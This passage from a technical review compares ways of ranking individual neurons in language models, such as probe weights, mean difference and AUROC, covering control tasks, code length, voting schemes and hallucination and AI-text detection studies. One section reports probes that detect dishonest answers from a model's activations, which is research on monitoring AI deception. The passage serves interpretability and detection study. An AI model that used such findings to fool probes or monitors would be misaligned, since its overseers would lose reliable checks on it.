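Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered its selectivity by 21.5. Cutting the layer to 10 units hardly changed accuracy on the real task, so the larger probe had far more capacity than it needed. Training on fewer sentences or adding an L2 penalty of the right strength also raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly failed to raise selectivity.

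Neuron rankings usually come from linear probes. These were the most selective kind in these experiments, but even the linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right. If a probe is tested on verbs that never appeared in training, memorisation can't raise its score, but its weights may still favour neurons that identify words.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks most promising. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest accuracy could therefore end up ranking neurons in the wrong layer.

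Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task because it removes ambiguity from language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. They argue that the ideal solution is then a lookup table, and that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although remembering words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a control task. They can, because each random tag depends only on the word, which can be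 identified from the activations.

Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have succeeded by memorising, not that it did. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes low selectivity similarly, but takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That goes too far, because a probe that doesn't memorise words may still rely on something that is only correlated with the property.

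The mean difference uses no classifier that could memorise labels, but individual words can still distort it. If "was" makes up 30 per cent of the past-tense verbs in the data, a neuron whose activation is 1 on "was" and 0 on every other verb has a mean difference of 0.3. Counting each distinct verb form once would shrink the difference to almost nothing.

Repeated words also make significance tests too optimistic. Suppose the data contain 100 verb forms, half of them past tense, and each form occurs 100 times. If a neuron's activation depends only on the form, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference in means between tenses is 0.2, because each tense has only 50 independent values. A formula that treats all 10,000 occurrences as independent gives 0.02, which makes the t statistic ten times too large. A control task would reveal this error: the researcher repeatedly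 assigns tenses to verb forms at random, recomputes the ranking and sees how high the top scores get by chance.

### Counting the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that needs no such search. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations relate to the labels in a simple way, a short message is enough.

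In the version that is easiest to compute, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block without a probe, which takes one bit per verb for two tenses.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so labels that the probe considers likely take fewer bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

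The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the position at which block $i$ ends, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, and this lengthens the code even if its final accuracy is high.

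Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before any context enters. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
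| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy gave the wrong answer for eight of them, while code length gave the right answer for all ten. Accuracy also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed, but the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart.

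The other version, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units during training. On layer 1, it shrank the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random tags. It also kept 664 of the 1,024 input neurons for the real tags, so it is a rather imprecise way to select neurons.

Researchers still use code length, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since a researcher can easily game either one alone. The mean difference avoids this trade-off because a neuron scores highly only if its own average activation changes with the concept, which is about the simplest way to encode a concept.

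### Information that was already in the input

A probe may decode tense easily because the words make it obvious. To find out how much the model's training contributed, researchers run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on that network's output tagged 96.3 per cent of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was 20.6, against 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, so the probe on the random network probably relied more on recognising words.

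Voita and Titov also randomised the layers above the embeddings, using a different set of texts. On the first layer, accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The embeddings alone gave 91.3 per cent and 462,000 bits. A random network therefore helps the probe, presumably by mixing in some information about neighbouring words. Direct rankings need the same baseline, because even an untrained BERT produced sentiment "signals". A large mean difference in a hidden-state coordinate may only reflect a difference between the embeddings of "walked" and "walks".

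Pimentel and colleagues took this concern to its logical end. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activations $R$. The probe's average loss on the correct labels, $H_q(T \mid R)$, gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

One view is that a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of how much information the activations contain, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information in the activations.

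The data-processing inequality says that computation can't add information about a label. If $S$ is the sentence, then $I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. In principle someone could then reconstruct the sentence from them, so no information is lost either:

$$I(T;S) = I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about tense as the input sentence did, whatever BERT has learned, so even a perfect probe would reveal only facts about English.

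Pimentel and colleagues' argument can't help choose neurons, because it would apply to every neuron alike. They support their assumption that different sentences produce different vectors by noting that sentences are countable while real-valued vectors are not. The same is true of a single neuron's real-valued activations, so every neuron would contain all the information about every concept, and none would rank above another. In practice, computers store activations with limited precision, so one neuron can't distinguish all sentences. Even where the information survives, it may be very hard to extract. An encrypted sentence contains the same information about tense as the original, but a linear probe on it would be useless.

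Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and urge researchers to define it more rigorously. Code length is one attempt to do so. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes another, measuring how much an observer with certain prior beliefs can learn from limited data. This quantity doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so the observer can learn more from a network's representation of a sentence than from the raw sentence.

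Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more information a probe could extract from multilingual BERT than from fastText, which ignores context. For parts of speech, BERT yielded more in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8 per cent of the total uncertainty about the label. For grammatical relations between words, it yielded more in all eleven, but by no more than 12.2 per cent. They present the fastText baseline as an improvement on control tasks. But according to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz later found in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that the two criteria are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

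### Properties that the task did not need

Training can also leave a property in the activations that is useless for the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement, and another on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes for tense on both versions and tested them on verbs the probes had not seen.

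Across four designs, the probe's scores after mixed-tense and past-tense training never differed by more than two points. In one design, it scored 81.14 per cent after mixed-tense training and 81.04 per cent after past-tense training, where guessing would give 50.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probes scored only 61 to 64 per cent, but whether tense had been useful still made little difference. They also trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s, and inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the presence of the *c* well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this information.

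These were small networks trained for one narrow judgement. Tense helps a language model predict words, so representing it is useful. The result is more troubling for concepts with no obvious role in prediction. It also applies to direct ranking, because a neuron that merely carries tense forward from the word vectors can have a large mean difference in both versions of the network.

### Correlates and badly chosen negatives

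Ravichander and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the activations contain something correlated with the label. What that might be depends heavily on the negative examples, those without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. Suppose a model has three neurons, each of which responds perfectly to one thing:

| Neuron responds to | Politicians' names | Other people's names | Other political words | Random words |
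|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | on | off | off | off |
| People | on | on | off | off |
| Politics | on | off | on | off |

If the negatives are other people's names, the politician neuron and the politics neuron look identical. The person neuron also looks identical to them if the negatives are random words, since those rarely concern people or politics. Isolating the politician neuron requires negatives that include both other people's names and other political words. Neither ranking rule can compensate for missing negatives, because both use the same columns of activations. Suau and colleagues had the same problem with direct ranking, where a detector for the word "note" could be mistaken for a detector for musical notes.

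A selected neuron's errors can hint at what it responds to. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron that activates on most examples of a concept, but also on many other inputs, may respond to something broader than the concept or to several unrelated things. If it activates on few other inputs but misses many examples, it may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French. Averaging activations over whole texts hides this distinction, because a neuron for French nouns and one for French verbs would both be active on average in French texts.

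Better labels don't guarantee that a probe will rely only on the concept's own features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), Kumar, Tan and Sharma report that a probe gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the concept's.

A simple calculation shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose one neuron is exactly +1 for past tense and −1 for present tense, and the data contain both equally often. Another neuron is +1 in stories and −1 elsewhere, which matches the tense in 90 per cent of cases:

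| | Tense neuron | Story neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weight without a penalty | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weight with an L2 penalty ($\lambda/N = 0.2$) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean difference | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The weights are from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Splitting the weight between the two neurons reduces the penalty, so the story neuron gets some weight even though the tense neuron alone predicts every label. The mean difference is affected much more because it is computed for each neuron separately, without adjusting for the part of the story neuron's gap that the tense neuron already explains. The probe's advantage over the mean difference shrinks if the tense neuron is noisy, since the story neuron then gets some weight even without a penalty.

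Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a correlate they already suspect. Control tasks were designed for single words, and Belinkov notes that how to apply them to properties of whole sentences is less clear. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted them to hidden states copied from a model's step-by-step solutions. States from early in a solution led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. In one control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave all states at the same position the same random label. In another, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between the labels and the states.

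In the layers the study focused on, all 50 probes trained on real labels had a higher AUROC than the controls trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain the probes' success, though some other correlate could. To apply the same control to a direct ranking, one recomputes the mean differences on the shuffled labels instead of training a new probe.

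### When a probe fails

A probe's low accuracy doesn't show that the model fails to represent a property, although Belinkov quotes several researchers who concluded this. The model's encoding may be too complex for the probe. Suppose two neurons each take the values +1 and −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a verb is in the past tense exactly when the two values match. A logistic regression probe would give both neurons a weight of zero and perform at chance, while a probe with a hidden layer could predict every label. Direct ranking would also miss both neurons, because each is unrelated to tense on its own, so even its mutual information with the label is zero.

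Hewitt and Liang found possible signs of such a code when they probed for the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. A bilinear probe, the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, was right 89.0 per cent of the time, and a probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9 per cent of the time. They conclude that the bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure. But the larger probe also scored 92.0 per cent on the control task, so memorisation may account for part of its lead. When they chose settings that made each probe more selective, the larger probe scored 92.8 per cent and the bilinear one 91.0, which narrowed the gap to 1.8 points.

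A larger probe also needs more training data, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, so it may fail for lack of examples even if the activations contain the property. In six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, their probes extracted slightly less information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText. Their theory rules out such a loss, and they attribute this to the limited training data. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BERT did better than fastText in Marathi, with 2,997 training words, and worse in Finnish, with 162,584.

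### Few examples and new kinds of text

Examples are especially scarce when researchers want to detect rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with only one to ten positive examples. They used activations from Gemma-2-9b to detect spam emails and from Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers. They trained some probes with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and others with all the negatives they had, which were 1,750 non-spam emails or 340 honest answers. They also tested the spam probes on text messages, though they had trained them only on emails.

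The table shows what the extra negatives added, on average, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positive cases detected when the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of the negatives:

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
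| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, but the benefit largely disappeared on text messages. Extra emails give a more precise picture of ordinary email, which may do little to help recognise ordinary text messages. The hallucination neurons selected by Gao and colleagues also failed on new material, doing worse than random neurons on questions about invented entities.

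The title's claim of reliability seems generous. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for current models, and they kept only examples that the model itself appeared able to answer correctly. They also averaged over the five best probes, which gives better results than a researcher could expect without knowing in advance which probes would do best. Larger models in the Qwen3 family tended to need fewer positive examples, though not consistently.

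Extra negatives should help direct ranking for a similar reason, because they reduce the standard error by which Welch's t divides the mean difference. If a neuron has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, the standard error is 0.63 with five positives and five negatives. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it falls to 0.45, and more negatives would barely lower it further. At that standard error, the largest mean difference among 768 independent neurons unrelated to the concept would typically be about 1.5, so a neuron with a true difference of 1 could easily rank below an unrelated one. With 50 positives, the largest chance difference would be about 0.5.

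Tyagi and Heimersheim also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples with these helped about as much as doubling it with real emails, but increasing it ten or twenty times made most probes worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

The method closest to the mean difference performed much worse. It classifies an email by comparing its activations with the average activations of each class, so repetitive synthetic emails can shift the average for spam. But probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving even with twenty times as many positives, although Tyagi and Heimersheim chose those features by mean difference. They trained the probe with an L1 penalty on the 1,024 features they kept, so it could still discard features that the mean difference had wrongly ranked highly.

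## Which rule has done better in direct comparisons?

Neither rule has clearly done better. Probe-based rankings usually score higher when researchers evaluate the selected neurons with a new probe, while the mean difference scores higher when they measure how well each method agrees with the others. Randomly chosen neurons often do nearly as well as either if there are enough of them.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

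Early studies tested a ranking with the same probe that had produced it. Suppose two researchers each do this for verb tense. The table, with invented accuracies, shows what they would have found if they had also swapped rankings:

| | Ranking from probe A | Ranking from probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 80% | 84% |
| Probe B | 70% | 76% |

Both probes do better with ranking B, but the first researcher reports 80 per cent and the second 76, which makes ranking A look better. The first figure is higher because probe A is the better classifier. A single accuracy figure reflects the quality of both the probe and the ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov call the first pitfall of neuron analysis. They recommend testing every probe with every ranking.

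The comparison covered the hidden-state coordinates of multilingual BERT and of XLM-R, another multilingual model. The data included nine languages, among them Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and English, and 13 grammatical properties, such as tense, number, gender and case. Not every language has every property, so there were 52 language-property combinations. Each was tested at layers 2, 7 and 12, for a total of 156 configurations per model.

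For each configuration, they ranked the 768 neurons by a linear probe's weights, by the greedy Gaussian method and by mean difference. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, making seven in total. They then tested each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, which predicted the property from only the top k neurons, for k up to 150.

In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best ranking. In others, the linear probe outperformed the Gaussian probe in the same way.

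Memorisation probably explains much of the Gaussian probe's success. It won with a bad ranking in most of the part-of-speech configurations, where a probe can memorise closed lists of words such as pronouns and determiners. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was also more selective than the Gaussian one in every configuration and ranking.

When few or none of the informative neurons had activations that followed a bell curve, the Gaussian probe's accuracy stopped rising early and sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value.

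A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for each. Both probes did significantly better with each ranking than with the random order, and better with the random order than with the reversed rankings. So all three methods tend to put informative neurons near the top.

For small sets, the greedy Gaussian ranking was the best of the three. Even the linear probe did better with neurons from this ranking than with neurons ranked by its own weights. As the sets grew, the weight-based ranking overtook the greedy one. Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons. The greedy search tries every neuron as its first choice but only a small fraction of the possible larger sets, so it becomes more likely to miss the best set. It also passes over informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian, because adding them doesn't help its probe. The weight-based ranking's poor results for small sets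 fit the earlier three-neuron example, where the neuron with the largest weight was useless alone.

The mean difference did reasonably well but usually came third when the chosen neurons were evaluated with a probe. That would be expected if many neurons are near-copies of one another, because the mean difference ranks copies side by side. Third place therefore doesn't mean that these neurons are less closely related to the property. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the neurons inside the model, the mean difference mostly came first.

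The weight-based ranking in this experiment also differed from Dalvi and colleagues' published version. Antverg and Belinkov sorted neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels. They had observed that the original took the same number of neurons for each label, even if one label had ten important neurons and another had two. Their version did better in early tests, so the comparison doesn't disadvantage the weight-based method.

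In every configuration, the three rankings shared more of their top 100 neurons than the 1.7 that three random selections would share on average. The rankings by weights and by mean difference usually overlapped the most.

The mean difference was also the most consistent across languages, and Antverg and Belinkov see the Gaussian ranking's inconsistency as a possible weakness. But the mean difference's consistency may partly reflect scale, because a neuron whose activations vary a lot can have a large raw gap for almost any property, in any language. In XLM-R, the top 100 neurons by mean difference overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair of configurations, including pairs for different properties. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that XLM-R encodes several properties in the same neurons. A few neurons with very large activations could produce the same pattern, and ranking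 by Cohen's d instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Letting the methods vote

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* goes further and argues that a probe is a poor judge of rankings altogether. Its evidence comes from 20 parts of speech in BERT. For each one, the classifier had to tell words with that tag from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier without a penalty, averaged over all tags and layers:

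| Selection method | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe weights | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| L1 probe weights | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Mean difference | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Intersection over union | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

With 30 neurons, the mean difference beats random selection by 11 points, but with 100 neurons it leads by only four. The paper concludes that a classifier can do well whatever neurons it gets, and attributes this to memorisation. Another possible explanation is that the information is spread so widely that any 30 neurons contain a good share of it. A control task with random labels could help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

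The paper also concludes that this test favours methods that resemble the judge, but the figures support this only weakly. L1 and L2 weights come from the same kind of probe, yet only the L2 ranking is clearly ahead of the mean difference. The L1 ranking leads by one point at 30 neurons and ties at 70 and 100.

Instead of a probe, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* lets the methods judge one another. The premise is that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. The overlap between two methods' top-s sets is

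$$o(m_1, m_2) = \frac{|S_{m_1} \cap S_{m_2}|}{|S_{m_1} \cup S_{m_2}|}$$

Two sets of ten neurons that share five have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The first score, AvgOverlap, is a method's average overlap with the other methods. The second, NeuronVote, compares a method with a single list combined from the other methods' rankings. A neuron gets points each time another method ranks it in its top s, with more points for higher places. The s neurons with the most points form the combined list, and the method's score is its overlap with that list.

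The table shows the scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net weights | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

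The order is quite different from the order in the probing tests. The L2 weights, which gave the highest accuracy, rank in the lower half. The greedy Gaussian ranking, which Antverg and Belinkov found best for small sets, is last among the real methods.

The paper describes the mean difference as the most consistent method, and it has the highest NeuronVote score in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R. But in BERT, the elastic net scores higher in nine of the thirteen layers (counting the input layer), usually by a small margin. The mean difference has a large lead only in BERT's last layer, with 0.515 against 0.391. The paper suggests that neurons in that layer are highly correlated. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated neurons and drop the rest, so its choices could easily differ from those of other methods.

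The methods also don't all agree closely. According to the abstract, they share over 60 per cent of their top neurons, and some pairs do. In BERT's first layer, the mean difference and the elastic net overlap by 66 per cent. But L2 weights never overlap with another method by more than 29 per cent, and the mean difference and intersection over union overlap with each other by at most 30 per cent.

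The 66 per cent figure also suggests that the paper's code ranked neurons by the absolute value of the mean difference, although the printed formula keeps the sign. A signed ranking would leave out every neuron whose activation falls when the concept is present, and these should be about half of the neurons with large absolute weights.

### Is agreement a sign of correctness?

Votes are good evidence when the methods casting them make independent mistakes, but three of the six methods here are the same linear probe with different penalties. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* acknowledges that a "lobby" of methods with nearly identical rankings could skew the result. It adds that a method would score badly if it found neurons that no other method had found, but considers this unlikely in practice as long as the methods are diverse.

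To check whether a group of similar probes had decided the result, the paper compared the mean difference with the elastic net using 15 combinations of the other four methods as voters. The elastic net won three times, each time with its close relative, the L1 probe, among the voters. With the L1 probe as the only voter, for instance, the elastic net scored 0.516 and the mean difference 0.449. The mean difference won in all seven combinations without the L1 probe. So the similar probes didn't produce the mean difference's victory, and they probably helped the elastic net.

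A less visible kind of dependence does favour the mean difference. Under an L1 penalty, a neuron's weight moves away from zero only if this reduces the loss faster than it increases the penalty. Take a logistic regression probe whose weights are all still zero, with equal numbers of words with and without the concept. The average loss then falls by $|\delta_j|/4$ per unit of weight on neuron $j$, where $\delta_j$ is the neuron's mean difference. The weight starts to grow only if

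$$\frac{|\delta_j|}{4} > \lambda_1$$

As the L1 penalty is lowered from a very high value, the first neuron to receive any weight is therefore the one with the largest mean difference. The same is true of the elastic net, because the L2 penalty has no slope at zero. A very strong L2 penalty also turns a probe's ranking into the mean-difference ranking, as the earlier algebra showed. All three penalised probes therefore become more like the mean difference as their penalties grow. This alone could make the mean difference agree most with the other methods, so its high score isn't independent confirmation that it finds the right neurons. The paper set every penalty to 0.01, and other values might have changed the scores.

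The paper's case study of a new method, MeanSelect, shows how much a similar voter can affect a method's score. MeanSelect divides the mean difference by the neuron's range of activations on words with the concept. In BERT's sixth layer, MeanSelect had an AvgOverlap of 0.374, higher than any of the six original methods, including the mean difference at 0.303. But the voters for MeanSelect included the mean difference, the method most similar to it, and the mean difference can't vote for itself. On NeuronVote, MeanSelect scored lower than the mean difference, at 0.476 against 0.550.

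All six methods also use the same activations and labels, so they can make the same mistake. For example, they may all select the story neuron from the earlier examples, and the vote would then count in its favour.

Voting also penalizes methods that avoid duplicate neurons. In the three-neuron example, if most voters ranked neuron 1 and its copy first, greedy selection would get a lower score for choosing the pair that decodes tense better. This may partly explain why the greedy Gaussian method did so badly. The paper considers it unlikely that a method would find neurons the others miss, but the greedy Gaussian method's selections come close to that case.

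### Overlap and stability in AI-text detection

In September 2026, Blicharz and Grunwald compared L1 selection with a direct ranking by AUROC for finding neurons in BERT that help to tell human-written text from the output of six language models. For each text, they took the hidden state of the special token at the start of BERT's input, which researchers often use to represent the whole text. They counted each of the 768 coordinates in each of the 12 layers as a neuron, which gave 9,216 neurons. They used 7,500 texts per language model, half of them written by people.

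The L1 method kept every neuron with a weight other than zero. The direct method kept neurons with an AUROC above 0.7 or below 0.3 if they also passed a significance test with a Bonferroni correction. The Jaccard index in the table is the same measure of overlap as above. The last column is derived from the others and is approximate, because they are averages over 15 runs:

| Source of the AI text | L1 neurons | AUROC neurons | Jaccard index | L1 neurons also in the AUROC set |
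|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 491 | 0.127 | 64 (86%) |
| MPT | 61 | 784 | 0.054 | 43 (71%) |
| LLaMA | 64 | 308 | 0.139 | 45 (71%) |
| Mistral | 58 | 238 | 0.148 | 38 (66%) |
| Cohere | 72 | 38 | 0.185 | 17 (24%) |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 86 | 0.096 | 15 (18%) |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude from the low Jaccard values that the two methods select largely different neurons, but in the first four rows the values are low mainly because the sets differ so much in size. Sets of 74 and 491 neurons can't have a Jaccard index above 0.15, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. For GPT-4, the L1 probe mostly picked neurons that AUROC had also picked and left out more than 400 others, as one would expect if many of those were near-copies. The methods do disagree for GPT-2, where the sets are almost equal in size and share only about 15 neurons, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

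The study doesn't establish which selection is better. In an appendix, Blicharz and Grunwald report replacing all the unselected neurons with their averages, a test in which a small loss of accuracy would mean the selected set was nearly sufficient. The reported losses are 0.03 to 0.11 points for L1 with five of the six language models, against 0.06 to 6.90 points for AUROC. But all six L1 figures, including 1.06 for Cohere, are identical to those in the main results for the opposite test, where they replaced the *selected* neurons.

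If the AUROC figures also come from the opposite test, they are larger for GPT-4, MPT, Mistral and LLaMA at least partly because the test removed four to thirteen times as many neurons. In that case, they would not show which set is closer to sufficient. Another appendix reports a test that does replace the neurons outside the L1 method's most stable selections, and its figures imply losses of about 2 to 8 points. The overlap figures don't depend on any of these tests, so they are safer to rely on than the claim that L1 did better.

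Blicharz and Grunwald didn't patch the neurons selected by AUROC, so their patching experiment can't show which rule is better either. They copied activations from machine-written texts into human-written ones and the other way round, and in both directions the L1 neurons flipped predictions at least seven times as often as random ones. But the predictions came from a separate L2 probe. The experiment also edited stored activations from all twelve layers without running BERT again, so a change in layer 1 had no effect on layer 12. The result therefore shows that neurons with weight in one probe also matter to another probe trained on the same texts.

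L1 selections became more stable as the number of texts grew. The table shows the average Jaccard index between selections from different random samples of texts:

| Texts per sample | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3,500 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 7,500 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Some of this increase is an artefact of the sampling. The samples came from a pool of about 10,000 texts, so two samples of 7,500 share three-quarters of their texts on average, while two samples of 1,000 share only a tenth. This growing overlap would make the selections more alike even if extra data didn't make the method more reliable. Comparing samples with no texts in common would avoid the problem.

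A weaker penalty also made the selection less stable. With 7,500 texts and GPT-4 as the source, the standard penalty kept about 80 neurons and gave an index of 0.75. A penalty one-tenth as strong kept about 283 and gave 0.54, probably because the choice between correlated neurons became more arbitrary. Blicharz and Grunwald didn't measure the stability of the AUROC selection, so their results don't show which rule is more stable. In the comparisons of whole directions described earlier, mean differences were more repeatable than probe weights.

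The choice of examples could matter more than the choice of rule. For text from GPT-4, switching from L1 to AUROC kept most of the selected neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald called a neuron stable if the L1 probe selected it in at least 12 of 15 runs, which left 45 to 62 neurons for each language model. None of the stable neurons for GPT-4 were also stable for GPT-2 or MPT, so BERT's activations may not represent "AI-written" as a single concept.

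### Can selected neurons beat random ones?

New probes restricted to these stable neurons reached 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for probes on all 9,216 neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald don't report the accuracy of probes restricted to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to judge how much the selection contributed.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ran such a comparison for hallucination. They studied MLP units in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer. Their score for unit $j$ is a weighted mean difference:

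$$R_j = \big|\bar{c}_j^{\,\text{hallucinated}} - \bar{c}_j^{\,\text{truthful}}\big| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert_2$$

Here $c_j$ is the unit's activation minus one of the inputs the model computes it from, and the bars denote averages over questions. The vector $w_j$ is what the unit adds to the hidden state when its activation is 1. Unlike the direct rankings described earlier, this score accounts for how strongly a unit affects the hidden state.

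For each model, they used 8,000 factual questions, half of which it had answered correctly. They selected as many units as the hidden state has coordinates, which is several thousand but less than 1 per cent of all MLP units. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes trained on these units and on control sets of the same size:

| Units | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
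| Random, from all layers (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| High variance but low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The lowest-ranked units performed barely above chance, so the ranking has some meaning. But random units did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that most of the top-ranked units were in the later layers, while random draws cover all layers. They suggest that many of the top-ranked units carry overlapping information.

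A simple model shows how overlap can produce this result. Suppose every unit in a set has the same Cohen's d, and the noise in any two units has correlation $\rho$. The best linear probe then adds up their activations, and the sum has a Cohen's d of

$$D = d\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}$$

where $K$ is the number of units. As $K$ grows, $D$ approaches $d/\sqrt{\rho}$, so correlated noise limits what a large set can achieve. The table gives the resulting AUROC for strong units with more shared noise and for weak units with less, using invented values:

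| Units in the set | Selected (d = 0.5, ρ = 0.1) | Random (d = 0.2, ρ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

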